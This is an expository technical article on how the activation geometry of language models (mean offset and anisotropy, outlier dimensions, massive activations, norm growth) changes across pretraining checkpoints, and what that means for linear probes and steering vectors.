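# How Activation Geometry Changes During Pretraining: Anisotropy, Outlier Dimensions and Norm Growth

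## Activations, checkpoints, probes and steering vectors

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It represents each token of the text as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors are the model's activations, and many of them together form a cloud of points. Activation geometry is the shape of this cloud, including its centre, how far its points typically lie from the origin, and the directions in which it is wide or almost flat.

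Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. During this stage, the centre of the cloud of activation vectors moves, a few entries of the vectors grow very large, their typical length drifts, and their variance spreads over many directions and later concentrates in fewer.

People who only use a model's output can ignore changes in its activation geometry, but these changes matter to researchers who work directly with activations. Such researchers build linear probes, which are small classifiers that detect from an activation whether, for example, a prompt is harmful, and steering vectors, which they add to activations to push the model's behaviour towards some concept. The values in both are set using one checkpoint, and the model may well have been trained further since.

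### The residual stream

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, the embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers, also called blocks. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token position to another, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position by itself. Neither part replaces the vector; both add to it. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, write the step as

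$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is what arrives at layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ stands for everything the layer computes. So $h_\ell$ is the embedding plus all that layers 1 to $\ell$ have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. An activation, in the strict sense, is the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position, and its entries are its coordinates.

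The same work describes layers as reading from and writing to the activation. A layer reads by multiplying the activation by a weight matrix, which takes weighted sums of the coordinates. It writes by multiplying its result by a second matrix and adding the product back to the activation, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it. A linear probe also reads by taking a weighted sum of the coordinates, and a steering vector is added to the activation in the same way as a layer's output.

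Elhage and colleagues also point out that this arithmetic favours no coordinate over another. Rotating every activation, and all the matrices to match, leaves the model's output unchanged. (The argument sets aside layer normalisation, which does treat coordinates one by one.) Two models trained from different random starts therefore need not share any coordinates, and a probe from one would be noise on the other. It makes sense to carry a probe between checkpoints from the same training run because the later checkpoint developed from the earlier one in small steps.

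### Layer normalisation

Before a layer reads, most current models rescale what it is about to read. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the usual method. For a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates, compute the mean of the coordinates, $\mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i$, and their variance, $\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2$. Then

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + b_i .$$

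The model learns the gain $g_i$ and the bias $b_i$ for each coordinate. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives $10^{-6}$ as an example value.

For $x = (3, 1, -1, -3)$, the mean is 0, the variance is 5, and LayerNorm's output before gain and bias is about $(1.34, 0.45, -0.45, -1.34)$. Multiplying $x$ by ten multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by ten, so the output stays the same. Ba and colleagues prove this for any vector and any scale factor. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023) interpret LayerNorm geometrically in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*. Subtracting $\mu$ removes the component of the vector along $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$, and dividing by $\sigma$ rescales what remains to length exactly $\sqrt{d}$ without changing its direction.

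Many newer models use RMSNorm, a simpler version that Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. It skips subtracting the mean and divides each coordinate by the root mean square of all the coordinates. The result still doesn't depend on the vector's length, but it does change when the same number is added to every coordinate. Adding 5 to every entry of the example gives $(8, 6, 4, 2)$. Layer normalisation returns the same answer as before, while RMSNorm returns about $(1.46, 1.10, 0.73, 0.37)$.

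Activation length still has an effect after normalisation, in two ways. First, the constant $\epsilon$ matters when activations are tiny. It changes the output by less than one part in a million when $\sigma = 1$, but shrinks it by almost 30% when $\sigma = 0.001$. The second effect is more important. A block that normalises its input computes almost the same output for a short activation as for a long one in the same direction, but the residual stream adds that output to the original, unnormalised vector, so a longer activation turns less. An output of length 1, at right angles to the activation, turns an activation of length 10 by nearly 6 degrees and one of length 100 by about half a degree.

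All this holds for blocks that normalise their input. Some architectures normalise a block's output instead, and those blocks do respond to the length of their input. A probe on the raw residual stream also has no input normalisation unless its builder adds it.

### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one step of training. Most developers publish only the last one. Researchers need a series of checkpoints from a single run to study how activation geometry changes, and a few groups have released such series.

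The most thorough checkpoint series is Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order, then trained all eight again on a version of the text without near-duplicates. They saved 154 checkpoints for each model: the random starting weights, every 1,000th step up to step 143,000, and ten extra ones at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, all within the first 0.4% of training. Activations have 512 coordinates in the smallest model and 5,120 in the largest.

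Pythia's drawback is its age, as each model trained on about 300 billion tokens, far fewer than recent open models. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, came out in February 2024, with successors in November 2024 and November 2025, according to *Project Greenhouse* (2026); OLMo 2 trained on some 4 trillion tokens. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two Swiss models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, with activations of 4,096 and 8,192 coordinates and blocks that apply RMSNorm to their input. They trained on 15 trillion tokens, fifty times as many as Pythia, and their intermediate checkpoints are also public. A trend that is still rising when Pythia's training ends might level off or reverse in a run of that length, and only checkpoints from longer runs can show whether it does.

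Longer series tend to have few early checkpoints, though. *Output Dilution* (2026) used checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 1,200,000 to study OLMoE, a relative of OLMo that sends each token through only some of its parts. The earliest checkpoint comes after 20 billion tokens, by which point Pythia already had 20 checkpoints.

Running the same sentences through every checkpoint in such a series keeps the text constant, so only the weights differ. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) used this method to study how models repeat earlier words of a text exactly, across 18 checkpoints and eight sizes of Pythia. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, used it to study geometry in OLMo 2 and Pythia. They found that the shape of the activation cloud changes back and forth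 while the training loss falls almost steadily, so the changes could not have been inferred from the loss.

Biderman and colleagues published the order of the training text, so researchers can also relate a change in a model to the text it had been trained on by then. They found that in models of 2.8 billion parameters or more, accuracy on a task begins to correlate with how often the task's terms occur in the corpus only after step 65,000. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) resumed pretraining the finished Apertus models on a mix that now included images and audio, for roughly 4 trillion more tokens at the smaller size and 2 trillion at the larger. They kept the architecture, so a probe from the old model still has the right number of coordinates for the new one.

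### Linear probes

A linear probe computes a score from an activation $x$,

$$s(x) = w\cdot x + b,$$

where $w$ holds one weight per coordinate and $b$ is a constant, and it reports that the concept is present when $s(x)$ reaches a threshold $T$. To build one, a researcher gathers texts that express the concept and texts that do not, records the model's activations for both at some layer, and fits $w$ and $b$ to tell the two groups apart. The model's own weights stay as they are. As *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) recounts, researchers commonly take good accuracy as evidence that the layer encodes the concept, and they take $w$ as the concept's direction. The same work warns that a probe may do best at a given layer merely because the two sets of sentences differ most in wording there.

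For example, Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested guardrails, which are filters that flag harmful prompts. They fitted linear probes to the activations of public language models and chose $T$ so that each probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts. They then switched to an updated release of the same model and kept $w$, $b$ and $T$ fixed. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

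The probes ranked examples almost as well as before. AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons. Unlike AUROC, a probe's operating point (its false-positive and true-positive rates at $T$) depends on the threshold. These updates were between released models, many of them after pretraining had ended, so the numbers do not apply directly to pretraining checkpoints.

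A frozen probe is fitted on one checkpoint and applied to another with its weights and threshold unchanged. A refit probe is the same kind of probe fitted afresh on the checkpoint under test, and it serves as the benchmark. If the refit probe does well where the frozen one does badly, the concept can still be read from the activations.

### Concept directions and steering

There is a simpler way to find a direction, with no classifier to fit. Average the activations of the texts that express the concept, average those of the texts that do not, and subtract:

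$$v = \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}.$$

Suppose a model's activations had only two coordinates, and averaged $(10, 3)$ on favourable film reviews and $(10, 1)$ on unfavourable ones. The difference-of-means direction is then $v = (0, 2)$, because the 10 shared by both averages cancels. If $v$ is used as the weights of a probe, the score $v\cdot x$ averages 6 on favourable reviews and 2 on unfavourable ones, and the threshold $T = 4$ lies halfway between. The weights of a fitted classifier will generally point in a somewhat different direction, because the fit also accounts for how widely the activations scatter in each direction and relies less on noisy directions.

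Steering uses the direction to write. At a chosen layer one replaces

$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha v,$$

where the number $\alpha$ sets the dose. In the toy model, $\alpha = 1$ moves the average unfavourable review to exactly where the average favourable one sits. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) provides a real case, from an image model that recognises individual animals in photographs. The researchers fitted probes for the animals' sex and age, used the probe directions as steering vectors at layer 9, and raised the dose step by step. The higher the dose, the more often the images that the model retrieved as closest matches flipped towards the chosen concept. A second measure, of steered activations leaving the region that ordinary ones occupy, began to rise only at $\alpha = 32$ and came near 100% at $\alpha = 64$. There is a usable range of doses, in other words, and someone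 has to find it by experiment on a particular model.

Adding the same vector changes short activations proportionally more than long ones. The relative steering strength is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the activations. In the film-review example, the added vector has length 2 and the activations have a length of about 10, so the relative steering strength is 0.2.

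### What can change in a cloud of activations

Five properties of the cloud can change from one checkpoint to the next, and each has its own measure.

1. The mean, $m = \mathbb{E}[h]$. This is a vector that all activations share, also called the mean offset. If it is large compared with the differences between activations, any two of them point in similar directions, a condition that goes by the name of anisotropy.
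2. The typical length, the average of $\lVert h\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_j h_j^2}$, or activation norm.
3. The scale of single coordinates, meaning the mean and variance of each one. Most are alike and a few may stand far out. In the largest Pythia model, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues measured single values some 3,200 times the median at the end of training and none of that sort at the start.
4. The covariance spectrum. The covariance matrix $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[(h-m)(h-m)^\top]$ records how the coordinates vary together, and its eigenvalues give the variance along each principal axis of the cloud. If a few eigenvalues are large and the rest tiny, the cloud is close to flat in most directions.
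5. The direction of a given concept. One finds $v$ or $w$ at both checkpoints and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the direction has stayed the same.

The five are not independent. For any cloud,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h\rVert^2 = \lVert m\rVert^2 + \sum_i \lambda_i ,$$

with $\lambda_i$ the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$. Activations can therefore get longer because the centre has moved away from the origin or because the cloud has widened, and a plot of lengths alone cannot distinguish the two. The spectrum ignores the mean, since the computation subtracts $m$ first. It also ignores rotation: turn the whole cloud and the eigenvalues stay put, while the coordinate scales and the concept's direction both change.

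*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) tested whether probe directions in vision models transfer between image styles, separately from any shift in the mean. The researchers fitted probes for the positions of animals in images of one style and tested them on images of another, after subtracting each set's own mean. The predictions correlated with the true positions at about 0.76. In a network with random weights, the correlation was zero or below.

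That comparison was between two kinds of image in one model. The analogous comparison for pretraining is between two checkpoints run on the same texts. Between checkpoints, the mean, lengths, coordinate scales and spectrum of the activations may all change while the concept keeps its direction. What then happens to a probe or steering vector whose values were fixed at the earlier checkpoint?

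## Anisotropy, or activations that point the same way

In many trained language models, the activations of two unrelated words point in roughly the same direction. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports the average cosine between random pairs of activations for five families of open models, including BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3 and SmolLM3. At mid-depth the average exceeds 0.85 in every model, equivalent to an angle of less than about 32 degrees. Some layers of OPT and Qwen3 reach 0.99, or about 8 degrees.

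Ethayarajh (2019) defined anisotropy as this average. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, write the estimate from $n$ random pairs of tokens as

$$\hat A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(x_i, y_i), \qquad \cos(x,y) = \frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}.$$

Random vectors with many coordinates are nearly at right angles. In a round cloud of points centred on the origin, where each point has 768 coordinates, 95% of pairs have a cosine below about 0.06. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) found that average cosines in transformers are far higher than in such a cloud. Timkey and van Schijndel sampled 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The average cosine was 0.10 and 0.13 for two older sets of word vectors, which give a word the same vector in every context. For four transformers, each at its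 most anisotropic layer, it was between 0.51 and 0.98, and a few coordinates accounted for most of the average cosine.

### The offset and the spread

Anisotropy can refer to either a large mean offset in a cloud of activations or unequal variance around the mean, which makes the cloud long in some directions and thin in others. The average cosine similarity mostly measures the offset.

To see why, write an activation as $x = m + e$, where $m$ is the mean offset and $e$ is noise that averages to zero. Let $v = \mathbb{E}\lVert e\rVert^2$ be the total variance of the noise, summed over all directions. A second, independent activation is $y = m + e'$. Then

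$$x\cdot y = \lVert m\rVert^2 + m\cdot e + m\cdot e' + e\cdot e'.$$

The last three terms average to zero, so the dot product averages $\lVert m\rVert^2$. The squared length of $x$ averages $\lVert m\rVert^2 + v$. If the noise spreads over many directions, both quantities stay close to their averages for nearly every pair, which gives

$$\cos(x,y) \approx \frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\lVert m\rVert^2 + v}.$$

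The denominator is the mean squared length of the activations, so the average cosine is roughly the share of that squared length that comes from the offset. If a model's average cosine is 0.85, about 85% of the mean squared length of its activations comes from one vector that every token shares.

Suppose $\lVert m\rVert^2 = 9$ and $v = 1$, with the noise spread evenly over 1,000 coordinates. The formula gives an average cosine of $9/10 = 0.9$. The approximation is good because $m\cdot e$ is typically about 0.1 and $e\cdot e'$ about 0.03, both small compared with 9. Centring the activations, which means subtracting $m$ from each one, leaves only the noise, and the average cosine falls to zero. The covariance matrix does not depend on the mean, so it has full rank both before and after centring, with 1,000 eigenvalues of 0.001.

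*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses the random-pair cosine and a more direct measure of the offset, the mean-norm ratio, which is the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors. In the example, the ratio is $3/\sqrt{10}$, about 0.95, and its square equals the average cosine.

Unequal variance needs a measure built on the covariance eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. One such measure is IsoScore\*, for which Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, derive a short formula:

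$$\mathrm{IsoScore}^\star = \frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i\lambda_i^2 \;-\; 1}{d-1}.$$

It equals 1 when all $d$ eigenvalues are equal and 0 when only one is above zero. Like the effective rank, it does not depend on the offset.

The two kinds of measure can disagree completely. In a cloud of activations centered at the origin, where one direction has variance 100 and the other 999 have variance 0.01 each, almost every activation lies close to a single line through the origin. Most pairs therefore point in nearly the same direction or nearly opposite directions, and their positive and negative cosines cancel on average.

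| Cloud in 1,000 coordinates | Average cosine | Effective rank | IsoScore\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset of length 3, total variance 1 spread evenly | 0.9 | 1,000 | 1 |
| The same cloud after centring | 0 | 1,000 | 1 |
| No offset, variance 100 in one direction and 0.01 in each of the others | 0 | about 2.5 | 0.0002 |

The cloud in the last row is close to one-dimensional, yet it looks perfectly isotropic by its average cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel describe the same two situations for a single coordinate. If the coordinate has a large, constant value, it adds about the same amount to every cosine, which raises the average without changing which pairs are most similar. If it averages zero but varies enormously, it determines which pairs look similar without changing the average.

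Multilingual BERT, a Google model trained to fill in missing words in about a hundred languages, may be a real example of the first row. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues, 2023) reports average cosines of 0.73 at the model's eighth layer and 0.61 at its output, and calls the model anisotropic. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) classifies it as isotropic because no single coordinate holds more than 1% of its variance. The texts differed, and perhaps the model versions too, but both classifications can be right.

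In Parupudi's tests of 19 models, the choice of similarity measure mattered mainly for those with concentrated variance. The tests used seven datasets of sentence pairs labelled for similarity. The best alternative to cosine beat it by an average of 0.055 in rank correlation with the labels on the nine models with concentrated variance, and by 0.001 on the other ten.

Centring can make activations look more anisotropic when a few of them are extremely long. If 99 activations out of 100 have length 1 and point in random directions, and the hundredth has length 1,000, the mean has length about 10. Subtracting it gives the 99 ordinary activations nearly the same large component, which raises the average cosine from about 0 to about 0.95. The huge single values in the largest Pythia model suggest that such extreme vectors do occur, so it is safer to set them aside before computing the mean.

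Average cosines between tokens and between texts are not comparable either. Many studies first average the activations of all the tokens in a text into one vector. If the noise in 20 tokens were independent, averaging them would leave $m$ unchanged and cut $v$ to a twentieth, which would raise an average cosine of 0.5 to 0.95. Tokens in the same text are not independent, so the real effect is smaller. It probably still explains part of the gap between the average cosine of about 0.99 that *Lost in State Space* (2026) cites for averaged BERT vectors and the 0.51 that Timkey and van Schijndel measured for single tokens in BERT's most anisotropic layer.

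### Where the shared direction comes from

The older explanation starts from word frequency. A language model scores each candidate next token $k$ by the dot product of the final activation $h$ with that token's vector $w_k$, then turns the scores into probabilities $p_k$. If $k$ is wrong, a training step moves $w_k$ by an amount proportional to $-p_k h$. A rare token is wrong nearly every time, so its vector repeatedly moves away from whatever direction the activations share. In many models the vectors $w_k$ also serve as the input embeddings, so this drift changes the network's inputs too.

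Godey and colleagues recount how this explanation developed. Gao and colleagues (2019) proposed that rare and unused tokens push all representations away from the origin in one direction. Biś and colleagues (2021) attributed this shift to the persistent updates in one direction, and found that subtracting the average vector left the representations almost perfectly isotropic.

Some of the evidence from multilingual models fits a link between frequency and anisotropy. At the last layer of multilingual BERT, Hämmerl and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.49 between English sentences, 0.56 for Spanish and 0.69 for Swahili, which had far less training text. But Sundanese, with even less training text than Swahili, averaged 0.64. In XLM-R, a second multilingual model, all six languages averaged between 0.995 and 0.997, too close to the maximum of 1 for any effect of frequency to show.

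Godey and colleagues tried to show that word frequency doesn't fully explain anisotropy. Models that read and predict single characters or bytes have no rare words in their vocabulary, so they should be much less anisotropic if frequency is the main cause. Yet each of these models was anisotropic in at least one layer, and they seemed more anisotropic than character-based models that still predict words or word pieces. Some bytes are rarer than others, so the test weakens the frequency explanation without ruling it out. Transformers trained on speech had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2 in every layer.

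They then proposed that anisotropy comes from self-attention. Each position has a query vector $q$ and a key vector $k$, each computed by multiplying the activation by a weight matrix and adding a constant. Position $i$ attends to position $j$ according to the score $q_i\cdot k_j$, and a softmax (exponentiate the scores, then divide by their sum) turns the scores into weights. In an untrained transformer block with BERT's initial settings, Godey and colleagues added the same random vector to every input and gradually increased its length. Attention grew sharper, with the largest weights rising and the smallest falling. On this view, training favours sharp attention, and an offset shared by all activations is an easy way to produce it.

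The algebra supports part of this. Write the query as its mean plus a deviation, $q_i = \bar q + \delta_i$, and the key likewise, $k_j = \bar k + \varepsilon_j$. Then

$$q_i\cdot k_j = q_i\cdot\bar k + \bar q\cdot\varepsilon_j + \delta_i\cdot\varepsilon_j .$$

The first term is the same for every $j$, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so the mean key has no effect on the attention weights. The mean query does affect them through the middle term, which favours the same positions $j$ whichever position is attending. Godey and colleagues attribute the sharpening to the growing product of mean query and mean key, but that product cancels in the softmax. A shared direction can still sharpen attention if it gives the queries a large mean.

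Self-attention doesn't always lead to high average cosines, though. Godey and colleagues themselves found low values throughout the image model ViT, and the image model MiT looked isotropic. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) reports substantial anisotropy in the residual streams of GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B, and much less, though still some, in Llama-2 7B and 13B. High average cosines can also occur without attention. *Lost in State Space* gives an average cosine of 0.9999 for the internal states of Mamba-130M, which has no attention and instead carries a running summary of the text from token to token. Those states are not residual-stream activations, so this counterexample is weaker than it looks.

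The sharpest disagreement is about Pythia. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*, reported that the large Pythia models are largely isotropic, and they connected this with the layer normalisation after the last block. But GPT-NeoX-20B, which has the same architecture, is anisotropic in the residual stream. Both results can hold if they come from different places in the network. The learned biases in layer normalisation can cancel a shared offset just before the model predicts a token, while every activation upstream still carries it. Anisotropy also depends strongly on the layer measured. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, the average cosine in BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 rises quickly over the first layers, stays high for most of the network and drops sharply in the last two layers.

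Centring is another source of confusion. For independent pairs, the average cosine of uncentred activations equals exactly $\lVert\mathbb{E}[x/\lVert x\rVert]\rVert^2$, the squared length of the mean after scaling every activation to length 1, so it can be high only if the activations share a direction. Godey and colleagues found that in several models this average didn't rise with the length of the mean vector across layers, and they concluded that anisotropy can occur without a drift of the mean. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the average cosine depends on $v$ as well as on the length of the mean. By the formula above, a layer with $\lVert m\rVert = 3$ and $v = 1$ has an average cosine of 0.9, while a layer with $\lVert m\rVert = 30$ and $v = 900$ has one of 0.5, although its mean is ten times as long.

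The evidence so far does not point to a single origin for anisotropy. Frequency and attention could each produce an offset through a plausible mechanism, and the known exceptions show only that a transformer does not have to end up strongly anisotropic.

### Anisotropy across training checkpoints

All the average cosines given above for trained networks come from finished models, so they don't show when the offset appears during pretraining or whether it keeps changing. Studies that use checkpoints mostly measure something else.

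Godey and colleagues followed MultiBERT, a set of retrained copies of BERT with public checkpoints, and computed the mean query and mean key of each attention head over 128 text samples. During training, the two means came to point in similar directions in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last layers. In one example head the means began to align within the first few steps, and in another they began to oppose each other only after 8% of training. Attention became sharper in every layer over the same period. The mean query is $W_Q m + b_Q$, so it can change through the offset $m$, the weights $W_Q$ or the constant $b_Q$, and these results don't by themselves show that the offset grew. Godey and colleagues say that they correlate factors and don't establish causes.

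Hämmerl and colleagues cite Yu and colleagues (2022), who found that the embeddings of rare tokens become anisotropic first during pretraining and seem to make the other embeddings anisotropic too. Machina and Mercer also followed models through training, and concluded that anisotropy doesn't develop the way earlier theories had predicted.

Bernas and colleagues made the widest use of checkpoints, studying ten models, including OLMo-1B and three sizes of Pythia. Their theory also attributes anisotropy to token frequency. In Pythia and SmolLM2, the embeddings of frequent tokens stay closer to their average position across checkpoints than those of rare tokens, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log-frequency and distance from that position. Any curved surface is nearly flat close to such a position. A displacement of size $t$ along the flat directions departs from flatness by only order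 $t^2$, so the gradients along those directions are larger, and training keeps strengthening the same few directions.

To test this, they took activations from the first 30% of training, subtracted their mean and found the few directions with the most variance. They then compared the strength of the training gradient along those directions and along an equal number of others. In the middle layer of OLMo-1B, the ratio fell from 59 in the first 30% of training to 22 in the last 30%. In EuroBERT-610m, a model for European languages, it fell from 21 to 2.3 at the middle layer but rose from 69 to 256 at the output of the first layer. Bernas and colleagues take the general decline as a sign that anisotropy forms mainly early and then persists.

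These ratios are weaker evidence for their account than they appear. The gradient of a layer's weights is a sum of products of an error signal and the centred activation, so it is larger along directions in which the activations vary more, even when the error signal is unrelated to them. The experimenters picked exactly those directions. In a second test, removing the high-variance directions usually makes the gradients more isotropic than removing others does, but isotropy improves almost automatically when the removed directions are the dominant ones. Both tests subtract the mean first, so they can detect uneven spread but not an offset.

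Bernas and colleagues also compared the leading directions of variation at successive checkpoints, which matters for probes, using activations from the feed-forward parts of three models. In the middle layer of Pythia-410M, the cosine between one checkpoint's directions and the next's was already 0.89 between steps 10,000 and 22,000, and reached 0.98 by the end. In the middle layer of EuroBERT-210M, it stayed between 0.24 and 0.66. So the leading directions can settle early in one model and keep changing in another. The Pythia analysis starts at step 10,000, about 7% of the way through training, so it doesn't cover earlier changes.

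Even a full curve of the average cosine over training would omit much of what a probe's user needs. The average cosine saturates near 1. With $v = 1$, raising $\lVert m\rVert^2$ from 9 to 90 more than triples the offset's length but raises the average cosine only from 0.90 to 0.99. The average cosine also doesn't change when the offset rotates. If the offset in the 1,000-coordinate example turns by 90 degrees between two checkpoints and keeps its length of 3, both checkpoints have an average cosine of 0.9. Yet the centre of the cloud has moved by 4.2, while the activations scatter by only 0.03 in any one direction. Detecting this move requires running the same texts through both checkpoints and computing $\lVert m_{\text{later}} - m_{\text{earlier}}\rVert$.

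## Outlier dimensions in the residual stream

In many models, most of the mean offset lies in a few coordinates. In the last layer of XLNet, a language model from 2019, Timkey and van Schijndel found that coordinate 667 averages 180. The other 767 coordinates average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77, and together form a vector of length about 21. When coordinate 667 is near its average, the activation therefore points within 7 degrees of that coordinate's axis.

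An outlier dimension, or rogue dimension, is a coordinate $j$ whose mean $m_j$ or variance $s_j^2$ over many tokens stands out from those of the other coordinates. The criterion varies between papers. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023) counts a coordinate if its variance is at least five times the average. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) counts a coordinate if its median value is among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. That study ran 50,000 Wikipedia fragments through eight models.

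*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) looks for outliers in the weights. BERT and its relatives apply layer normalisation to each block's output, so an unusual gain or bias at one coordinate shows up directly in the activations. The paper counts a coordinate as an outlier if its gain and bias both lie at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half the layers.

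### How outlier dimensions differ from massive activations

Outlier dimensions have large values at most tokens. Massive activations are even larger values that occur in a few fixed coordinates at a few particular tokens, usually the first. Variance alone may not distinguish the two. For example, a coordinate that is 1,000 at the first token of every 128-token text and 1 everywhere else has a variance of about 7,700, so it will probably qualify as an outlier dimension even though its median is 1.

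Macocco and colleagues found between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions in the last layers of their eight models, out of 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates. An established test detected no massive activations in those layers. Massive activations typically number four or fewer per model, are about 1,000 times the average value, and are most prominent in the middle layers.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that a model can also have outlier dimensions without massive activations. This is the case in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, where a learned slot absorbs surplus attention so the first token doesn't have to. In Qwen3-Next, no activation exceeds 38.5, yet coordinate 1572 is consistently larger than the others across tokens. Massive activations can also occur in an outlier dimension. In the larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, coordinate 1423 exceeds 1,000 at the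 first token and is also unusually large at most other tokens.

Older studies often mix the two phenomena. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the rogue dimensions in their four models respond strongly to full stops, to the first position of the text, or to both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine between two first tokens exceeds 0.99, compared with 0.62 between other tokens. First tokens make up one in 128 of the tokens in their sample, too few to shift the average cosine much, but they can inflate a coordinate's variance.

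Qiu and colleagues class the outliers that earlier work found in BERT mostly as massive activations. This fits poorly with a measurement by Kovaleva and colleagues, who found that up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values at the coordinates they had identified.

A dimension that is an outlier at one layer may not be one at another. In Pythia-12B, most of the outlier dimensions in the last layer are ordinary in earlier layers. In Pythia-12B and most of the other models, the last layer has many more outliers than the other layers. Kovaleva and colleagues say BERT's outliers stay in the same position throughout the network, but they only count a coordinate as an outlier if it recurs across layers.

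### Cosine contribution by coordinate

Timkey and van Schijndel split the average cosine into one term per coordinate. The cosine of $x$ and $y$ is a sum over coordinates, so coordinate $i$ contributes

$$CC_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x_i\,y_i}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}\right],$$

and the contributions add up to the average cosine. For independent pairs, $CC_i$ equals $\left(\mathbb{E}[x_i/\lVert x\rVert]\right)^2$. It is never negative, and it is large only if the coordinate keeps the same sign at most tokens and takes up a good part of the activation's length.

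Timkey and van Schijndel measured how far the same coordinates also determine which pairs have high cosine similarity. They removed the coordinates with the largest contributions, recomputed the cosine of every pair, and correlated the new cosines with the old. The squared correlation, $r^2$, is the share of the variation in the original cosines that the remaining coordinates explain. The table gives their results for a late layer of each transformer and for two older sets of word vectors.

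| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Share from the largest three | $r^2$ without the largest | $r^2$ without the largest three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
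| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3% | 8% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 11% | 30% | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The residual stream of each transformer in the table has 768 coordinates. In layer 11 of BERT, removing one of them makes the similarities almost unrelated to their original values.

Anisotropy doesn't require outlier dimensions, however. In the eighth layer of multilingual BERT, Hämmerl and colleagues found that two coordinates contribute 0.55 of an average cosine of 0.73. At the model's output the average cosine is still 0.61, but the seven largest coordinates contribute only about 0.10 of it, so the offset there is spread over many coordinates. (These are cosines between averaged sentence vectors, so they aren't comparable with the table.)

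A simple repair is to standardise each coordinate, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$z_j = \frac{x_j - m_j}{s_j}.$$

Timkey and van Schijndel compared the cosines of 4,577 word pairs with human ratings of how similar or related the words are. Standardising the activations brought the cosines closer to the ratings in every layer of all four models except the early layers of BERT. The last layers had matched the ratings much less closely than the middle layers, but after standardising they matched them as well or better, so they already contained the information about word meaning.

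Subtracting the mean alone also helped in most cases, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. The rogue dimensions there have very high variance, which centring does not change, so they still determine which pairs look similar.

### Token frequency

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) attribute the outliers to the skewed frequencies of words. They ran Wikipedia text through BERT and correlated the size of each activation's outlier coordinates with how often the token occurs in text like BERT's training data. For both of BERT's outlier dimensions, 308 and 381, the correlation was far higher than for random coordinates. It peaked in the first layers for 308 and in the middle layers for 381.

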